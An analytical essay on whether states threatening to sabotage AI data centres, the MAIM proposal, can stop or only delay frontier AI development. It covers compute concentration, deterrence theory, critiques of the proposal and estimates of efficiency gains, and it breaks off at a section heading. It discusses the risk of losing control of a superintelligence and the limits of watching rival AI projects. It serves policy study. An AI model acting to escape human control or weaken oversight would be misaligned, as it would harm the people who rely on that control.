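# Can threats against data centres stop frontier AI development, or only delay it?

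## What slowing and stopping AI development mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and they do the most computationally demanding work in a small number of very large data centres. Because this work is concentrated in so few places, some strategists think that states could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage these sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) called this dynamic Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and likened it to nuclear deterrence. States would make such threats out of fear that a rival will build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and either dominate the others or lose control of it.

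*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that big data centres will "at some point" no longer be necessary for advancing the frontier, because algorithms and hardware will keep improving and developers will learn to train models on scattered machines. Whether threats against data centres can stop frontier AI development or only delay it depends on whether and when that point comes, and on what counts as stopping.

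### Why the work happens in a few places

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training creates the model by adjusting those numbers over a huge body of examples, and inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use compute, a term for the chips and the calculations done on them. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs.

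The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro with enough memory would need roughly 400,000 years to do the same computation. Developers finish in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

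Those chips have to pass data to each other quickly, so engineers place them close together. A group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job is called a cluster. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A large cluster therefore needs a lot of electricity in one place, and few places can supply it. Developers can spread the work over several sites, but Epoch AI points out that this requires more permits and more network links that can fail during a run. In late 2025, it expected centralised training to remain the norm for two years, but said this was "far from clear".

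The sites have grown very fast. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in November 2026, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware. San Diego draws about 800 on average. (Epoch expects such figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.)

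A hyperscale AI data centre is hard to hide because its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors and thousands of workers from many firms help build it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features an analyst can identify from orbit, including the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. The chips are not visible, and small or medium-sized data centres in ordinary buildings may have no recognisable signature.

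Such a site also cannot easily protect itself. An article in The Conversation on drone strikes in the Gulf describes commercial data centres as large, relatively fragile and without air defences of their own. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, which Connor Martin discusses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

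A few giant sites do not hold all the compute that matters. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to around 16 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of those. Google, Meta and cloud companies whose customers do other things held much of the rest. The big sites are also used for more than training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users. An attack on a training site may therefore also disrupt a service that many people use, which raises both the harm it causes and the risk of retaliation.

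### Effective compute

Chips are only half of what determines how capable a model a developer can train. The other half is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, better training methods or better data. Multiply the two and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

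Suppose a cluster can carry out a training run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sabotage destroys eight-ninths of its chips, and nobody replaces any of them. Suppose efficiency also triples each year. The figures below count efficiency as 1 in the year of the attack.

| Years after the attack | Physical compute left (10²⁶ FLOP) | Efficiency | Effective compute (10²⁶) | Effective compute without the attack (10²⁶) |
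|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

Suppose an attack leaves a developer with a ninth of its chips, and training efficiency triples each year. After two years, the damaged cluster can train the model that the intact one could have trained on the day of the attack. In general, if an attack divides physical compute by *k* and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the developer needs log *k* / log *g* years to get back to where it was. Because the delay grows only logarithmically with *k*, halving the surviving chips, to an eighteenth of the original number, would add less than eight months.

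The tripling is an assumption, but a plausible one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure for algorithms and multiplies it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for rising investment, so that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. The assumption that research continues at its old pace after the attack is more doubtful, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Large enough sabotage could therefore slow the growth of efficiency and make the delay longer than the one shown in the table, though buying new chips would shorten it.

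### Threats that work and threats that fail

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to be worse off if they do. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), written for military readers, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces the other side that the attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens it with penalties beyond the failure.

A state that threatens to corrupt any large training run its rival starts is using denial, since the rival would spend the money and get no model. Threatening to wreck the rival's power grid in response is punishment. A missile aimed at a data centre can serve both purposes, because it ends the training run and destroys billions of dollars' worth of equipment that was earning money from customers.

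The distinction between denial and punishment matters a good deal once training no longer needs large sites. Denial then stops working, because a state that loses its big data centre can train its model elsewhere. Punishment might work for longer, because the rival would still hate to lose the site. But its success would depend on how much loss the rival would accept to keep developing AI, and a government that expects superintelligence to settle its contest with other powers might accept quite a lot.

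A threat that works also differs from one that a state has to act on. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* founded much of this theory, distinguished coercion, which needs a decision by the other side, from brute force, which does not. He wrote in the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that "successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out." If a threat against data centres works, they stay standing, and the restraint can last for as long as the threat remains believable and AI development still requires the data centres. If the rival trains its model anyway and the state bombs them, deterrence has failed. The bombing is brute force, and it delays the rival for as long as the damage takes to repair. It also uses up leverage, which Biddle illustrates with hostages, who are no use to a kidnapper once dead.

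The threat works only under demanding conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a clear red line, a way to monitor it, and the ability and will to carry out the sabotage, and it leaves open whether a state could sabotage the same rival repeatedly. Successful threats are also hard to identify because, as Biddle observes, outsiders cannot tell why a state held back, since it may never have meant to act. Past strikes can therefore show how much delay force has caused, but they are a poor guide to how often a threat has made force unnecessary.

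### Three things that "stopping" can mean

"Stopping" AI development can mean disabling a particular rival's project or freezing the frontier, so that nobody trains a model more capable than the best that already exists. Most ambitiously, it can mean permanently keeping everyone from reaching some fixed level of capability, such as superintelligence. Slowing is a weaker aim than any of these, because someone still reaches a given level, only later than they otherwise would have.

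If one state wrecks another's cluster and keeps developing AI with its own cluster, the frontier still advances. Mutual deterrence is supposed to prevent this by making every participant vulnerable, but it binds only the states that take part.

Freezing the frontier would take more than a fixed cap on the size of data centres. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a "performance effect", in which better algorithms and cheaper hardware let a fixed investment in compute yield a better model each year. The frontier would therefore still advance under a regime that tolerated clusters of today's size and destroyed anything larger. To hold effective compute constant, the regime would have to shrink the permitted size each year in proportion to the growth in efficiency. At the yearly tripling assumed above, a site of about 115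 megawatts could in two years do the training that takes New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts today, even without better chips. That is close to the 100 megawatts below which Epoch AI finds data centres harder to spot.

Even a real freeze can fail to keep a capability out of reach, because a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach over time. This is the access effect, the other effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model applies equally to a level that nobody has reached yet. Suppose deterrence holds perfectly for ten years, and no state trains anything better than the best model of 2026. If research on algorithms and chips continues, the price of superintelligence keeps falling, from what only a superpower could afford towards what a mid-sized company could. The world would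 then be closer to building superintelligence at the end of the freeze than at the start.

Conversely, models might improve every year without ever reaching superintelligence, either because some obstacle prevents it or because governments allow ordinary progress but block the final steps. Such a regime would not stop frontier development, but it would achieve its founders' main aim of preventing superintelligence.

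A delay can still be useful. In Pilz and colleagues' account, the biggest investors reach a dangerous capability first and smaller actors reach it later, which gives governments time to prepare defences. Whether a few extra years are worth the risk of war depends on what a government would do with them.

### The ways round

A state or company that wants to go on despite a threat to large sites has five main options.

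- **Rebuilding:** it can replace what it has lost, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.
- **Better algorithms:** it can find methods that reach the same capability with fewer calculations, and so with a smaller cluster.
- **Cheaper chips:** it can wait for hardware that performs more calculations per dollar, which brings the same training run within reach of poorer actors.
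- **Dispersal:** it can divide one training run among many sites, an approach that, according to Bengio and colleagues, has already helped to make many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities.
- **Copying:** it can download, steal or closely imitate a model that someone else has finished, though this spreads capabilities that already exist and does not by itself raise the frontier.

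A threat of sabotage affects the rebuilding of data centres much more than it affects the development of better algorithms or the copying of models. Satellites can watch a site being rebuilt, and the attacker can strike it again. Researchers develop better algorithms in offices and on small clusters, and a copied model can fit on a portable drive. An assessment of strikes, export controls, treaties and pauses should therefore ask how many years of delay each could add before these other routes make large sites unnecessary, and whether any of them could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach after that.

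## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

The most widely discussed plan for using such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, stay competitive, and use MAIM to deter each other from using superintelligence to dominate the world.

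### Who deters whom, and from what

The argument starts with a state that is behind in the race to superintelligence and fears both that a rival will dominate it and that the rival will lose control of its AI. A rival with superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else's, perhaps even their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect the state that is behind to sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to try to build superintelligence.

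In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility. They also want governments to maintain it deliberately, by talking to each other about what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

The possible responses escalate from espionage against the rival's AI projects to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it also suits an attacker who doubts that the milder measures will work, and that the wider hostilities turn deterrence by denial into deterrence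 by punishment.

The line a rival must not cross is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They single it out because a country only months ahead could use it to leave everyone else far behind.

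Under MAIM, companies could keep training better models and selling access to them, as long as they did not hand the research over entirely to machines. The regime would try to delay superintelligence, not halt all frontier development. But the progress it permits also brings superintelligence closer. Abecassis uses the word "breakout" for the distance between acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage over other states, and he thinks it would be extremely short.

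A state might try to escape the threat by putting its data centres underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that this would take too long and cost too much. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the sites are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that effort spent on protection would reduce competitiveness. This argument is good for a state in a hurry but weaker for a patient one, and a deterrent that works would take away much of the reason to hurry. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a defender of the proposal suggests that a state could widen the threat to cover any project that tries to build a large underground data centre.

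### How long the standoff should last

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as a standoff "not meant to persist for decades", whereas nuclear deterrence has lasted for more than seventy years. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off superintelligence "for some years", without saying how many, until states can move to a regime that is easier to verify.

The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the standoff should end. As AI spreads through the economy, governments grow richer and see more to gain from trading with each other than from fighting. Once relations have improved, they run an intelligence recursion slowly, under the supervision of several states and with an agreement on how to share the benefits. The paper therefore proposes MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence until states can build it together and carefully, not to prevent it permanently.

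The delay may not be long enough, because the threat has to last for as long as the diplomacy takes, and large data centres may stop being necessary before then. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate this problem and suggest that AI systems could help with inspections "in the far future when AI development requires less centralization" or less compute. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold quotes this passage in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and objects that such tools do not exist, and might not exist until AI has passed the dangerous thresholds.

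The phrase "far future" also seems optimistic, given that Epoch AI's forecast of centralised training covered only two years. If developers stopped needing large sites after five years, and the great powers took fifteen to reach their understanding, MAIM would have to last ten years without its main target. Inspectors would have to be ready at the start of that period, and states would have to let them in.

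### Rebuilding, dispersal and an offer to stay vulnerable

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared MAIM with seven features that they believe made nuclear deterrence work. They found four missing and the other three in doubt. For example, an incoming nuclear missile is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

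Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether an attack would succeed matter most for how long any delay would last. They argue that a developer could rebuild, use better algorithms or spread training across several sites, and that a government that cares enough can hide or harden its sites. They conclude that a state may not be able to make the threat credibly, because it cannot be confident that its attack would work.

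Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it and keep enough weapons to hit back. MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it finishes, which doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker or the attacker to have a protected second arsenal. This is a fair answer to the worries about attribution and retaliation, but it doesn't address rebuilding and dispersal. If anything, it makes them more serious, because the threat is only as strong as the disruption it can cause. On that point, Hendrycks and Khoja say that AI development is "currently" vulnerable and that protecting it "in the near term" would be slow and costly, which leaves the longer term open.

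In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper goes further, arguing that states that value the stability of mutual vulnerability "might agree to centralize their compute anyways". The commenter adds that they could also disclose how much compute they have, where it is and what it is doing, and choose not to harden their sites. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their own missile defences and so kept each of them exposed to the other's weapons.

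Under an agreement of this kind, though, MAIM would rest on a promise that somebody has to check, rather than on a physical fact about how developers have to train models. Checking would get harder every year. If efficiency triples every year, a developer will need only 1/243 of the compute after five years to train a model as good as today's best. A training run that now takes a site of New Carlisle's size would then need a little over four megawatts, or around forty of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A promise to keep large clusters in the open would not cover a cluster that small, so the parties would have to declare far smaller holdings of chips. Countries outside the agreement would be free to ignore it.

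Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would dare to carry out the threat. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same fact to defend MAIM. They argue that a vague threat can deter, because American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly which attacks would trigger it, and no rival has tested them. But if that threat has protected the American power grid, it could also protect American data centres, so the example supports the critics at least as much as it supports MAIM.

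### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis assessed MAIM using general deterrence theory rather than the nuclear comparison. He checked it against seven conditions that a successful threat has to meet.

| Condition | What Abecassis finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Recursion is the last possible moment to react, and AI approaches it gradually |
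| Others can monitor the red line | Developers themselves cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government sees less than they do |
| States can communicate it clearly | The proposal does not define it precisely |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably slow a project without making it fail |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Open attacks carry large risks, though a ladder of smaller steps might demonstrate resolve |
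| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | A delay looks small beside the prospect of dominating the world |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Caution might restrain it, but fear of a rival could push it to gamble |

Abecassis expects an attack on either a model's training or the hardware to slow development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If someone interferes, they can resume from a version saved before the damage. Attacking the hardware is difficult for a different reason, because the chips sit in many places, belong to several organisations and are not all of the same kind. The owners would probably notice the attack and cut the power before it damaged most of the chips.

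He also draws on two tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotage each other covertly, but both continue development at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development. He admits that the sample is small. Such games also mainly reflect what their players and organisers find plausible.

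If sabotage only delays AI development, a state that wants to deter it has to escalate towards punishment, where the danger of war is greatest. Abecassis suggests moving the red line instead, so that states act on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, long before anyone comes near recursion. Outsiders can see both, which makes monitoring easier. But a red line at data centres loses value as fast as large data centres do. A line at chip factories should stay useful for longer, since dispersed training also needs chips, but it does nothing about the chips people already own or about better algorithms.

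Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals enough time to disrupt it. If recursion turns out to be too late a line, they say, the transparency arrangements built up under MAIM would help states commit to earlier ones. This runs into a circular problem that Abecassis had already pointed out. Under MAIM, states get inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but they need inspections to tell which projects have crossed it. He sees a way out only if states threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, which he regards as close to blackmail.

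### Why a credible threat might still fail

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubt that the threat of attack would deter a state even if it were credible and the attacks would work. The state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or defied the threat and was hit, so it may as well continue.

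Some algebra helps to show how far this argument goes. Let *V* be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence and *p* the chance that sabotage prevents it. Let *C* be the additional loss if the attack comes, including wrecked equipment and perhaps a war, and let *K* be the value of the AI that the state may keep if it complies. On average, defiance is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, and compliance is worth *K*. The threat deters if *K* is the larger of the two, which happens when

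*p* > (*V* − *K*) / (*V* + *C*)

The RAND argument in effect sets *K* and *C* at zero. The right-hand side is then 1, and a state that has any chance of success will try. Both values seem too low. MAIM forbids recursion but allows ordinary AI, so a state that complied would keep its data centres and the income from them, and an attack would put both at risk. If, for example, *V* is 100, *K* is 10 and *C* is 20, the threat deters when sabotage has more than a 75% chance of success.

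These numbers are invented, but they show how dispersal could undo the deterrent well before large sites become useless. If sabotage had a 90% chance of stopping a project at a single giant site, the threat would work. If the developer then spread its training over several sites and the chance fell to 50%, the threat would fail, even though every site remained open to attack. To deter the state again, its rivals would have to raise *C* from 20 to more than 80, which would be hard without threatening things other than data centres. Threatening sabotage that only delays the project would fail too, because the state would still expect to reach superintelligence, even if three years late.

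The model leaves out what each state believes about the other. If a government expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, complying would mean losing its independence without a fight. It would therefore have little to gain by complying, and *K* could be negative.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND argument that "to be considered useful, MAIM does not need to prevent ASI [artificial superintelligence] development." Even if a rival were determined to race, they argue, escalating interference would make it spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods than recursion. Its refusal to negotiate would also show everyone else what it intended. They add that in practice no state would race at all costs against such a response, but they offer little evidence for this, and the benefits they list are those of slowing a rival down.

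In the later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Frontier training happens at a small number of giant sites, and destroying a few of them would interrupt the current runs. The larger set of targets matters because the owner could resume training elsewhere unless the attacker also hit much of the remaining compute, including what cloud companies hold. Mazarr also observes that a state that reached superintelligence before it was hit could block the attack, and that each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoia.

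Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered the point about paranoia. They argued that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that talks about red lines should reduce the danger. The remaining disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, with no single moment at which one country can dominate the rest. On that view, there is never a good time to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to turn a small lead into an enormous one, which would give rivals a strong reason to attack but less time to recognise it.

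Mazarr's alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise seek stability through a more resilient AI industry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Governments that took this advice would deliberately remove MAIM's targets. Threats against large sites would also give developers a reason to pay for dispersal earlier, although it is usually discussed as a technical trend that depends on engineers solving certain problems.

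### What outsiders can see

A government cannot threaten a project it does not know about, and Arnold's article in AI Frontiers is mostly about this difficulty. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, compute and data centres, when a new algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning more from the same data could matter as much. Satellites cannot detect any of these changes. Development also takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency can report it.

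His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American developers spent on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The example is good evidence that outsiders can misjudge how much a developer can do with limited compute, but weaker evidence that such a developer could secretly reach superintelligence first, because R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already announced.

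A state could misjudge its rival's progress in either direction. The United States might interpret China's stockpiling of advanced chips as a bid for superintelligence when the chips were for a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a new model architecture. Arnold adds that the spying needed to avoid such errors creates another problem, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it as well. In the exchange under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the paper's defender is unconcerned about this and says that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also leaves two states with the model instead of one, which is at odds with the policy's aim of holding superintelligence back.

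Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to the RAND researchers, that poor visibility is a feature of AI races in general. They may well be right that MAIM does not cause the problem, but the problem still weakens MAIM, and more so as projects get smaller. They also argue that a red line can be vague, as many legal standards are, so long as governments keep talking about what they would tolerate. Such a line can discourage a state from testing the limit in public, but it does not help against a project whose owner believes that nobody is watching.

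### Delaney's estimate of a six-month delay

After his article with Wildeford, Delaney tried to put a probability on the whole argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the threatening, although he thinks that Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI. He breaks the argument into three claims:

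- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70%.
- If China expects this, it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% too.

Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that the MAIM dynamic slows AI development by at least six months, "and quite possibly much longer".

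That conclusion does not quite fit Delaney's definitions, because his claim about Chinese action already includes a six-month delay. Read literally, his figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that attacks cause such a delay, and a 25% chance that they cause it and the United States also gives way. In the other 17%, American developers lose at least six months and keep going. Neither figure properly includes the outcome that supporters of deterrence would most want, in which the American government expects attacks and decides not to race. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate its probability separately.

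The result is also sensitive to small changes in Delaney's three figures. Raising each by ten percentage points gives a product of 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and he lists reasons on both sides of each. Chinese intelligence services will follow American AI closely, for instance, but many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China would go to great lengths to protect its sovereignty, but it might prefer to steal American models and keep up. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but their government might think it could continue AI development in hardened sites or with distributed training. Delaney replies that compute is now very centralised, and that protecting it would take long enough for China to catch up. He also thinks that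 the most extreme nuclear attack on his list would set AI back by years.

Six months is a fairly low threshold. If efficiency triples every year and nobody replaces the lost hardware, a developer falls six months behind when it loses a little over two-fifths of its chips. Delaney separately considers whether a regime could survive for years or decades without some country secretly trying to build superintelligence, but he gives no probability. He thinks this depends crucially on verification, because without it each side will worry that the other is cheating and will want to cheat first.

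### Strikes on data centres as a policy proposal in 2026

How governments would behave depends on what they believe about superintelligence, and there is little sign that they hold the beliefs Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires. Mazarr wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there. According to most of the reports he had seen, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

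By September 2026 strikes on data centres had at least become a subject for policy papers. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) reports that Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama who now works at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, urged the United States to prepare for possible military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent China from reaching AGI. According to a Chinese news item, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Stokes wants the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies, as an early step in planning, to begin assessing what intelligence they would need for a "preventive strike" on the sites where China trains and runs such systems. This reverses the roles in Delaney's analysis, with the United States as the attacker.

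That same month, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026). In Gunitsky's account, the minister did not threaten to sabotage American AI. The Chinese response to Stokes was hostile. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed the proposal to American anxiety about falling behind. MAIM needs both countries to accept that an attempt at superintelligence would provoke sabotage, and Peng's reaction suggests that a Chinese audience may see such a threat as plain aggression.

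## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

A threat against large data centres works only while a dangerous model needs such a data centre, so how long the threat works depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The examples so far have assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Serious estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.3-fold to sixtyfold. The threat could work for decades at the low end of that range, but would stop working within a few years at the high end.

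### What researchers have measured

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a statistical model that related performance at predicting text to model size, amount of training data and date. They attributed improvement that size and data could not explain to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which compares the main estimates, gives their result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the required compute falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

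The data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho has since pointed to a worse problem in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. The statistical model assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

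A second estimate draws on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To isolate gains in efficiency, they estimated how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation use the same methods and differ mainly in size. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. However, the first two generations implied about fivefold and fourfold, the third implied twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

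In an appendix to the same paper, Ho and colleagues try a more direct method. For each narrow band of capability, they find the first model to reach it and record how much less compute later models needed. The median reduction is about tenfold a year, with individual bands ranging from twofold to 400-fold, and they call the method "quite unreliable". In their example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would imply that efficiency improves 244-million-fold a year.

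Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) measures the fall directly, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that combines ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a twentyfold reduction, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold. A comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models makes the result more plausible, because the later one, released seven and a half months after the other, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute.

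Each trend line is based on only a handful of models, so one bad compute estimate can greatly change its slope. One line shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. Scher chose the weights for the average by judgement. Many of the later models also use much more compute to reason before they answer, so some of the measured saving is compute that has moved from training to inference.

Ho's review of this work estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, when training after the pretraining stage is included. Ho cautions that his answer might change from one day to the next. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Ho led two of the papers and wrote the review, and Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Two other findings offer some support. An older study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in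 the Intelligence Explosion* found that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved about every nine months. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b also easily beats GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. It is reasonable to say that the compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen severalfold a year, but it is much less clear that this would continue under a regime that kept clusters small.

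### Catching up with a capability and reaching it first

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute requirement falls after somebody has already reached a capability. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if compute stayed the same. Catching up is usually easier. Followers know that the thing can be done, and they may know roughly how. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho mentions, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. (That figure leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.)

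*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that more training compute drove most of the improvement at the frontier, while methods shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the study period. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Developers also differed by as much as 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same result. A developer with inefficient methods could therefore gain more from one good leak than from years of industry-wide progress.

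Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found limited progress at fixed compute. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute on each of six benchmarks. Limits fitted to earlier models described later ones well on four of the six, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. The stability on those four is hard to reconcile with a tenfold efficiency gain every year in all capabilities, although a test on which models already score near the maximum can't show much improvement.

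For deterrence, the distinction matters more than the exact numbers. If threats prevent anyone from building superintelligence, a hidden project will have no superintelligent model to copy, and the computing it needs would fall more slowly than Scher's rates. Those rates would apply once one state succeeded and others could steal its model or train on its answers. Even before then, a hidden project could get useful training data from the best of the ordinary models that MAIM permits.

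### How much of the gain is better data

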